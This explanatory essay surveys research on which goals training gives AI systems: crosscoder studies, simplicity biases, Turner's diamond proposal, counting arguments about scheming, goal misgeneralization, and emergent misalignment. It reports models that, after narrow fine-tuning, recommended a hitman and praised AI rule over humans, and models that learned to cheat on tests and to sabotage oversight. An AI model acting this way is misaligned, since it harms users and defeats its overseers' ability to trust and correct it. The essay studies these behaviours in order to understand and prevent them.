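Researchers can also look for new concepts directly, by comparing a model's features before and after reward training. The difficulty is that the two versions may store the same feature differently. A *crosscoder* is a small network that translates between them. It reads the internal activity of both models on the same text and describes it with a single list of features, f, most of which are zero at any moment. It then reconstructs each model's activity from that list:

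â₁ = D₁f + b₁ for the original model, and â₂ = D₂f + b₂ for the trained one.

Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features. Each feature ends up with two vectors, d₁ and d₂, which describe what it contributes to each model. Its share in the trained model is

‖d₂‖/(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖),

where ‖d‖ is the size of a vector. A feature with sizes 1 and 3 has a share of 0.75. A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the trained model.

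In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, one with reward and the other by imitating written solutions. Most features had a share close to 0.5 with both methods. Imitation produced many features with shares above 0.8 and removed many old ones, while reward produced very few at either extreme. The results were similar for a Llama model.

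The copies also behaved differently outside mathematics. Qwen3-4B's score on a test of common sense rose from 20.1% to 50.5% after reward training but fell to 19.6% after imitation. To find out why, Shi and colleagues collected questions from five general-knowledge tests that the reward-trained model got right and the original got wrong. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the reward-trained model on the questions from every test.

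Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14–46% of those questions. Turning the features up in the original models, with no further training, let those models answer 12–56% correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the knowledge but did not use it. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the trained models had answered all these questions correctly and the original models none of them. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the trained models' scores and raise the original models' scores, and some of the new correct answers to multiple-choice questions may be luck.

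Researchers can also restrict the adjustment to the weights. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to a matrix as the product of two much thinner ones. At the size they chose, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would get 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. This was enough for their model to learn which method suited which problem. They didn't report how small the correction could be and still work.

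Some features do seem to be new. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had learned from reward to call external tools. Their crosscoder reserved some features for the trained model. Amplifying one of these raised the share of requests for which the model called the right tool by 65 percentage points (plausible range 48 to 82), though they tested only 40 requests.

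The strongest of these features respond to the fixed format of a tool call, not to a general idea of using tools. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the original model's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the model began to name the right tool 6.8% of the time but never produced the right format. This suggests that the two models partly share the ability to choose a tool and that reinforcement learning added the format. However, the separation is partly built in, because the crosscoder had to reserve some features for the trained model. An ordinary crosscoder, without this requirement, needed 33 features to get a similar effect.

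A crosscoder can also miss an important change. A model that learns to apply f and then g may use the same features as before in a new order, and the comparison would classify them all as shared. The internal evidence therefore fits both the view that reward selects among old solutions and the view that it builds new combinations, but it counts against the view that reward training on tasks like these gives a model many new concepts.

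### Goals that need a concept the text never supplied

Suppose a company rewards a language model for keeping a chemical plant safe, and the only warning of an explosion is a pattern in the sensor readings that nobody has described. If Yue and colleagues are right that reward only selects among concepts the model already has, the model will settle on whichever of them best predicts the reward, such as high pressure. This is the same substitution as fetching red boxes instead of heavy ones. Avoiding high pressure will keep the plant safe until the pattern occurs at low pressure.

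The pattern may instead be a combination of familiar quantities, such as pressure rising while temperature falls. The experiments with strings and circuits suggest that reward can teach the model to respond to it, provided that the model sometimes does so by chance or has seen a few examples. Without either, the model could learn nothing, as happened with Qu's models that had already learned F and G perfectly.

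A pattern that involves something the model doesn't represent at all is harder to learn. Qu's models that knew only F never improved, but their reward was all or nothing. A plant could give partial credit for every hour without an alarm. AlphaZero didn't need partial credit, because it played against itself and every decisive game had a winner to learn from. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reward could teach a language model basic skills from scratch. They expect random exploration to be too inefficient and recommend teaching such skills from examples first, but people can't write examples of a concept they don't have.

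The crosscoder studies provide limited evidence about this case. They found few new features, but people have written a great deal about mathematics and tool use, so the models may not have needed new concepts to earn the reward. A fairer test would reward a model for a distinction that its training text never described, then look for a feature that tracks that distinction.

Asking the model about the concept may also not be enough to find such a feature. Qu taught some models only F and then showed them 300 mixed examples, and these models learned to use G inside longer sequences. Before reward training, they already solved a few of these sequences but scored between 0% and 1% when asked to perform G alone. A developer who tested G only on its own would have concluded that the models lacked it and could not pursue any goal that required it.

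## Why might training limit goals to simple functions of learned features?

A system can have all the concepts a goal requires and never pursue it, because training rewards behaviour, and many goals produce the same behaviour. Suppose that in the training warehouse the heavy boxes are always red and the light ones always blue. A robot earns the same reward whether it pursues heavy boxes, red boxes, or boxes that are red before 2030 and blue afterwards. Something other than the reward must determine which of these goals it learns.

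One hypothesis is that training favours goals that are simple to compute from the features a network has already learned. Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Let φ be the features a network already has, and let C(g | φ) be the number of extra parameters it needs to compute the goal g from them. Under this hypothesis, gradient descent finds a goal with a small C(g | φ) among those that earn close to the maximum reward. "Red boxes" needs a single weight on the colour feature. "Red before 2030 and blue afterwards" also needs a date and a switch, and "heavy boxes" needs a new feature if the robot doesn't already represent how heavy things are.

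"Simple" can mean several things. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments*, part of a longer study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes the length of the program that would do what a network does from the number of parameters the network itself uses. Program length depends on the choice of programming language, so Carlsmith mostly uses parameter count, as C(g | φ) does. He also warns against defining "simpler" as "more likely", which would make the hypothesis true by definition. In his view, the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity is that a system that uses fewer parameters for one thing has more left for others that earn reward.

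### Learning with frozen features

A calculation supports the hypothesis for networks whose features stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights on them. The output is then wᵀφ(s), as with successor features. One can choose directions in the space of features so that the features vary independently along each. Let λᵢ be the strength of direction i, meaning the average squared size of the features along it. If training reduces half the average squared error in steps of size η, each step removes a fraction ηλᵢ of the error along direction i. For small steps, the share of the error left after t steps is

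(1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλᵢt).

When the learning rate times the number of steps (ηt) is 5, 0.7% of the error remains along a direction of strength 1, and 95% remains along a direction of strength 0.01. The weak direction needs 100 times as many steps to reduce its error by the same fraction, so a target that lies along it may remain almost unlearned when training ends.

For example, suppose a robot is learning to give heavy boxes a score of 1 and light boxes a score of −1, and half the boxes are heavy. Its colour feature is 1 for red and −1 for blue, which matches the right score for 90% of boxes. Its camera also picks up how far each shelf sags, and this feature is 0.1 under a heavy box and −0.1 under a light one. The sag identifies heavy boxes perfectly, but the signal is faint. If both weights start at zero, they change as follows:

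| ηt | Weight on colour | Weight on sag | Score for a light red box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 5.14 | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 9.72 | −0.95 |

For a long time, the robot would fetch light red boxes even though its features contain everything it needs to judge every box correctly. Relying on colour also makes it learn about sag more slowly. The weight for sag initially changes at a rate of 0.1 per unit of ηt, but this rate falls to about 0.036 once the robot relies on colour, because colour already explains most of what sag could explain.

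The formula is exact only for a weighted sum trained on known answers. A deep network trained on reward also has to discover which actions work, so the formula is only a rough guide to the goals the network will acquire.

### When the features change

Training usually adjusts the features as well. Suppose the robot has only the sag feature and can amplify it. Its score for a box is then wb for a heavy box and −wb for a light one, where b is the size of the feature, initially 0.1, and w is the weight on it, initially zero. Each step of gradient descent changes them by

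Δw = ηb(1 − wb) and Δb = ηw(1 − wb).

If b is frozen, 95% of the error remains at ηt = 5, as before. If both w and b can change, growth in either one speeds up the growth of the other. About half the error then remains at ηt = 3 and only about 2% at ηt = 5, so the faint feature is learned much faster than when it was frozen.

This works only if the network already has some trace of the feature to amplify. If b and w both started at exactly zero, neither would ever change. Random weights presumably give a large network faint traces of many features determined by its input, which would help to explain how AlphaZero could develop concepts from a random start.

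For a deep network, a matrix called the *neural tangent kernel* describes how a training step on one input changes the output on others, and its eigenvalues play the role of the λᵢ. In a footnote to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner observes that these eigenvalues seem to adapt to the task, so that a network more quickly learns things similar to what it has already learned. He expects a network trained on human data to acquire values that are simple extensions of its existing features.

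The limit is therefore tighter the less training changes the features. In the comparisons of language models before and after reward training, most features stayed the same, which suggests that reward training is closer to the frozen case. AlphaZero's training, which ran for a million steps from random weights, is much further from it.

### Could a diamond concept become a goal and stay one?

Turner's essay applies this idea to the diamond problem, with the more modest aim of training an agent that makes a lot of diamonds. The essay describes a hypothetical training process, though Turner doesn't claim the details are right. A network first learns to predict a large amount of data and so presumably forms a concept of diamond. It then learns to move a robot's body by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. Finally, it receives reward for approaching diamonds.

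After a batch of attempts, gradient descent strengthens whatever made the robot approach the diamond when that earned reward. The network already has a feature for a nearby diamond and already knows how to approach things, so linking the two is a small change. Turner describes the result as "IF diamond seen, THEN move towards it". Other features are active at the same time, however, so he proposes penalizing the robot for approaching other objects:

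| Object | Reward for approaching | Object present | Shiny | Gem | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sapphire | Negative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| White shiny object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Five chairs | Negative | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the last column matches the reward. Turner suggests inspecting the network to see which features a diamond activates, then choosing objects until only the diamond feature matches the reward. He also mentions putting a "diamond" label under the stone, which should activate the concept more strongly and would correspond to a larger λ in the frozen calculation.

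This approach doesn't require anyone to define how pure a diamond must be. The more strongly a situation activates the concept, the more the robot is drawn to it, so it should head for typical diamonds. Turner wants the robot to develop this attraction early, before it understands that it is in training, since it could then fake its preferences.

The agent then gets harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. It will form new and perhaps alien concepts as it learns, but the diamond concept contributes to every success. Turner argues that this gives it "job security", because a replacement would have little reward left to predict. Colour limited the learning of sag in the same way. If the diamond concept predicts the reward perfectly, training stops pushing the agent towards a rival concept.

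The same effect would protect "shiny" if the robot learned that concept first. The protection also doesn't last if another concept predicts the reward better, as sag eventually did. For instance, rewarding the robot for approaching a convincing fake would favour "looks like a diamond to people", just as labelling mistakes favoured the human simulator in the vault. Turner expects occasional mistakes like this to have only a small effect.

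A reader commenting on the essay questions whether the order of learning matters so much in very large networks. Each update changes such a network only slightly, so it behaves more like the frozen case, where the order matters less. Gradient descent also strengthens every feature that contributed to a success, so a large network might keep many rival concepts at once.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that several nearby concepts would fit the reward, so the agent might come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than the existence of diamonds. He also argues that a robot trained only on diamonds would never learn to think well, and that tasks hard enough to teach it to think would also reward other drives, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

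Turner answers that the agent may well value such things, but asks why it would value them instead of diamonds rather than alongside them. He agrees that the diamond goal may not form properly, and considers this one of the most likely ways the plan could fail. But he thinks fairly simple measures could prevent it, so he sees it as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

Turner's reply is strongest for glitter and cut stones, since the trainers can show the robot glittering glass and uncut diamonds. A preference for being near diamonds is harder to rule out, because the robot earns its reward by getting near them. To separate that preference from one for diamonds themselves, the trainers would have to reward the robot for diamonds it makes and never visits. In Turner's story, the finished agent has separate drives for acquiring, making, seeing and being near diamonds. He expects the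 agent to compromise among them. It could, for example, collect a hundred distant diamonds first and look at the nearby ones later.

Soares's other main objection is that an agent's values may change when it reflects on them. People have to resolve conflicts between their own values, and it isn't obvious how they will do so. Someone who could never kill many people face to face might still order a bombing. After noticing the inconsistency, they might decide to care more about distant people, or less about people in general. An agent with many drives would face similar choices, and Soares sees no reason to expect it to favor diamonds.

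Turner replies that an agent that makes most of its decisions based on how many diamonds will result would reject any change to its values that it expected to produce fewer diamonds. This assumes that the diamond drive is already dominant when the agent starts reflecting. A reader of the exchange suggests that drives involved in thinking itself, such as curiosity or the pursuit of power, might have more influence at that point. Turner still considers reflection a legitimate worry. He also says he never meant to build an agent that maximizes diamonds and nothing else, which Soares regards as the real problem.

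### Counting goals

Some researchers argue that training will probably produce a bad goal because there are many more bad goals than good ones. They usually make this argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a system that earns high reward honestly needs a fairly specific one, so they expect training to produce a schemer.

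Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get every training example right is therefore

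19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

and almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. But networks do learn to add. The bad solutions aren't out of a network's reach, either. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

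Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic puzzle, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing a point along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint gives 1/4. Without knowing how the chord is drawn, one can't say which answer is right.

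A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay argued in a comment that they should have counted programs instead of functions. Counting programs favours simple solutions, because a short program leaves more bits free to take any value. Memorizing 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits, since each sum is one of 19,999 numbers. Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. Among programs of N bits, about 2^(N − 1,000) then add correctly, while only about 2^(N − 14,200) memorize the examples, whatever they output for other sums. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

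The same comment argues that counting programs still favours bad goals, because a program that sets its goal to whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. The argument assumes that the system can already scheme, in which case nearly any goal leads it to give the right answers in training and the reward hardly restricts its goal. A system that can't scheme would earn a low reward if its goal were random.

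In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader argues that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The author replies that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution regularly produces legs. Counting can therefore give a starting estimate, but the estimate's reliability depends on how closely the count resembles the process that selects the goal. For a network that starts with useful features, the relevant count is the number of ways to build a goal from those features.

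### What it costs to point at a concept

Carlsmith estimates how much simplicity could matter once a model has its concepts. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters for concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 of them, each takes at most a million parameters on average. Any capable model needs a concept of honesty to represent the world, whatever its goal is. Making honesty the goal therefore requires extra parameters only for a pointer that directs the rest of the model to pursue that concept.

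Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take far more parameters to learn, but somebody who understands both concepts doesn't obviously need more parameters to pursue it than to pursue pleasure. Even if concepts had numbered addresses of different lengths, the difference in parameters needed to point to them would be small. A model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, could give each one a 50-bit address. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical concept would take 50 parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

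By these figures, a goal that needs a new concept could add 20,000 times as much complexity as one that points to an existing concept. A preference for simplicity would then strongly favour existing concepts over ones the model lacks, but would do little to favour one existing concept over another. That supports the hypothesis as a limit on goals, but makes it a poor way to predict which goal a system will get. That may depend much more on which concepts were active when the reward arrived, as in Turner's story.

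Carlsmith points out that if simplicity did decide between existing concepts, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a system trained entirely to collect gold coins might end up with that goal. He doubts this, partly because it ignores the path that training takes. He also cautions that the pointer is a toy model. Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that networks will store a goal in a separate place, since training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They prefer to treat a goal as a description of patterns in behaviour. In the warehouse calculation too, the robot's goal is just the weights it uses to score boxes.

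*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats simplicity as one of several influences on an AI's motivations. Training strengthens motivations that lead to rewarded behaviour, but it never searches all of them, and current models still behave partly as their earlier training on text would suggest. A single general motivation, such as seeking reward, may need fewer parameters than a patchwork of separate habits, but the habits may be faster to use because the system doesn't have to work out each time how an action serves its goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out the effect of reflection on motivations, which was one of Soares's concerns.

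### Do better concepts make strange goals simple?

The researcher Richard Ngo has argued that pressure towards simplicity could push a very intelligent system towards goals that people would find meaningless. Intelligence involves finding patterns, and patterns let a system store what it knows more compactly. Ngo suggests that the same pressure applies to how a system represents its goals, because there is no sharp line between having a goal and believing that something is good.

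He then asks which goals would be simplest for such a system. A goal is easier to specify if you can score each small region of space, such as a cubic nanometre, separately and add up the results. You can count copies of a tiny molecular pattern this way, but you can't measure freedom this way. A goal with no local boundary may also be simpler, because "everywhere I can affect" can be stated in terms of physics, while "in this room" depends on human conventions about what a room is. The simplest goals might therefore resemble filling the universe with copies of a small pattern.

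Reward might not stop a system's goal from getting simpler, because a system that understands its training could behave well whatever its goal was. Ngo compares this simplification to the way some philosophers replace many separate values with the single aim of maximizing pleasure. He presents the argument as a plausible possibility, not a firm prediction.

One objection is that describing a goal more briefly doesn't change the goal. Suppose an agent has to pick a number from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. After it learns the concept of an even number, it can describe the goal in one word, but it still picks the same numbers. Ngo answers that some old goals don't translate so easily into new concepts. For somebody who believed the earth was flat, "reach the edge of the earth" was a simple goal. A modern person can keep it only by imagining a different world, so they would more naturally replace it with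 going into space or reaching the poles. In this ontology shift, the simplest way to translate the goal changes what the agent pursues.

Another reader objects that greater intelligence also adds concepts. A mouse has no idea of calculus, so a person's idea of calculus can't be a more compact version of the mouse's. People also seem to have more complex goals than dogs, and some mathematicians want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Each concept may become more compact while the number of concepts, and of goals that use them, grows.

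Ngo accepts part of this. In his example, a park ranger who learns about evolution could forget many facts about animals and work them out again when needed, but keeps them because remembering is faster. The ranger also gains new categories, such as "costly signalling", to organize the facts. Ngo therefore replaced his claim about compression with a weaker claim that more intelligent systems organize their concepts around a few fundamental ones. He also thinks a system might resist having its goals simplified, because the change would harm its existing goals.

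These objections leave Ngo's conclusion uncertain, but they and his argument share the claim that matters for the hypothesis, that a goal's simplicity depends on the concepts available. To describe the goal of picking a prime, an agent that knows only the individual numbers from 1 to 10 has to list 2, 3, 5 and 7. Once it learns what a prime number is, "pick a prime" is as short as "pick an even number".

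If the hypothesis is right, the features a network has at a given time limit which goals training can give it. Developers could examine a model's concepts to estimate which goals the next round of training might produce. They would have to examine the model again afterwards, because any new concept it had learned would make new goals simple to express in terms of its features.

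## What have experiments found about the goals that training instils?

A system shows *goal misgeneralization* if it keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. Researchers first demonstrated this in small agents that play video games. In a game, they can separate things that always appeared together in training and see which one the agent pursues.

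### Agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

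An agent that moves right without seeking the coin will still hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

"Run right" describes only one component of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, the one that chose moves. Another component predicted reward. Its predictions were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it, moving away from the place with the highest predicted reward. The same training had given one component the target of moving right and the other the target of the end wall,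 when the intended target was the coin.

Another game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Language models can show a milder version of this. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, some grids contained a key but no door to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key.

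### Which feature becomes the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to pursue colour rather than shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a different explanation. Each agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue inputs. Yellow appears in both the red and green inputs, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. If it uses only the green input, it can detect a green line but not a pure red one.

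The researchers tested agents with a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. An agent's choice between the lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. If an agent relies entirely on its green input, the goal "reach yellow lines but not green ones" lies outside its concepts, even though its camera records the difference between yellow and green.

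Very unusual preferences sometimes arose by chance. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still good at the maze.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the preferences of such agents form a consistent ranking. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, or first one object and then another. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. If the agent has a consistent ranking, one score per object should predict its choices:

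P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

The agents should choose an object with a score of 2 over one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

The rankings mostly followed the features of the objects in training. Shape mattered more than colour, although Langosco and colleagues' maze had suggested the reverse, and crosses stood out most. Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, even when the second goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the second goal's other feature gained less. This resembles the "job security" that Turner expects a diamond concept to have. It also means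 that the order of training on the same two goals can affect the resulting preferences.

### Making the difference count in training

The obvious remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and its substitute call for different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a CoinRun level after training with coins placed at random in the rightmost fifth. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing coins at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

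A small share of such levels is not always enough. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner can miss at most 1% of the cheese, so training may stop improving it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose choosing training levels by their *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent gets. An adversary that selects for high regret will pick the mazes with cheese elsewhere, where the mouse may get none. They proved that an agent which keeps its worst-case regret close to the minimum can't misgeneralize badly on any mixture of the available levels.

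In two of the three games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the cheese maze, every version of the regret method worked when only 1% of the levels did so. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it was given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

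The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels. If the designers can't tell real diamonds from perfect fakes, an adversary can't create a level where the reward separates them.

### From insecure code to general malice

Language models can change in stranger ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a result they first reported in 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (gave it a short extra round of training) on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

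The fine-tuned GPT-4o also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Another model scored the answers to eight selected questions and judged 20% of them misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

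Betley and colleagues compared several kinds of training data:

| Training data | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, given without warning | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance for a class | No |
| Examples of obeying harmful requests | No, although the model then obeys such requests |
| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Yes, mostly when the questions resemble the training data |

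The third row contains the same code as the first, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the answers matters. Giving someone flawed code without telling them implies a malicious or careless author, while giving it to someone who requested it for a class doesn't.

It is debatable whether these models have acquired a goal. Betley and colleagues distinguish the behaviour from goal misgeneralization because they consider it diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that recommends murder to one user and praises AI rule to another may not be trying to achieve anything. The maze agents' choices fitted a single ranking of objects, which is closer to what a utility function describes.

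### Looking for the cause inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o for features that could explain the effect. The team, at OpenAI, used a *sparse autoencoder*, which lists the features active in a single model much as a crosscoder does for two. They worked in four steps:

1. They recorded the model's activity on 44 test questions before and after training on bad examples.
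2. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most.
3. They *steered* the original model with each one, adding the feature's direction to its internal activity, and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment while leaving the answers coherent.
4. They read the texts that activated those 10 most strongly.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona to the original model made it malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The toxic persona also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before tests showed any misaligned answers.

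One proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character from ordinary text. On this account, training on bad code strengthens a malicious character because that makes bad code more likely, and the model then also shows the character's other behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also found general misalignment after rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example. They conclude that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This fits Carlsmith's idea that pointing to an existing concept takes very little information. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of these models' written reasoning.

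*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* recounts that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a single "misalignment direction" in a model's activity, calculated from the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction suppressed the misaligned behaviour, even in models trained with different bad advice from the model it was taken from. Nadaf measured the similarity of such directions across independently trained models as 0.90, where 1 means identical and chance would give about 0.11.

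A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine and nothing else. Soligo and colleagues produced such a model only by penalizing changes in its answers on other subjects. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarizes their comparison of this narrow solution with the general one, which is to give bad advice on other subjects too. The general solution fitted the training data better, withstood disturbances better, and took the same form across training runs. A preference for simple functions of existing features would predict this result, because "give bad advice" uses one feature, while "give bad advice only about medicine" also needs a condition.

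### Suppressing the feature

Nadaf tested whether the model has this structure before anyone trains it to misbehave. He had an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion parameters read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in the model's activity must reflect how it represents the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

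Nadaf then removed this shared set of directions from the model's activity throughout training on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. When the directions were added to the model without training it on the bad examples, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

The same intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in the training examples, so it didn't produce a model that gives bad advice on one subject and otherwise behaves well. The result still suggests that training depended on the existing directions, and that no substitute formed quickly when they were unavailable. Removing the directions only from the weight updates had no effect, and neither did editing the weights afterwards.

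Nadaf's experiments also failed to reproduce an important control result. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and models trained on the same code for educational purposes did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. In a measurement of the first training step, insecure code did push the model towards misaligned answers more than educational code did, but only by about 7%, and ordinary chat pushed it more than insecure code did. The evidence that training responds to the apparent intent behind the code is therefore much weaker for this model than for GPT-4o.

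Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) had more success with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17–35%, compared with less than 0.5% for good advice on the same subjects. In an aligned Gemma 3 model, amplifying a feature that responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode made 62% of answers misaligned. Amplifying a feature for the assistant's role reduced a misaligned Llama model's rate from 22.9% to 1.7%.

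Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Training on these pages hardly made the models malicious, though it often made them incoherent. After another model rewrote the pages as questions and answers, training on them raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. The researchers suggest that training may attach an existing character to the role of the assistant rather than teach the model a new one.

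The effect may also be less stable than these results imply. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o almost completely. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models also seemed to recover almost at once, but this was largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. With the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the underlying disposition.

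### Cheating in realistic training

Commercial models learn to cheat on tests that score their work, which is called *reward hacking*, whereas nobody trains them on deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but gave no misaligned answers on the main test. The toxic persona was nevertheless more active in one of the models.

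In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it in coding environments that the company had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage. Standard safety training fixed its behaviour in chats but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

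Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. This resembles Betley and colleagues' control, in which the code was requested for a coding class, because in both cases the act no longer implies a bad character.

### Can training instil any goal if someone tries?

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary image networks can perfectly learn randomly assigned labels for photographs. A bias toward simple rules therefore doesn't stop a network from learning a complicated one if nothing simpler fits the data.

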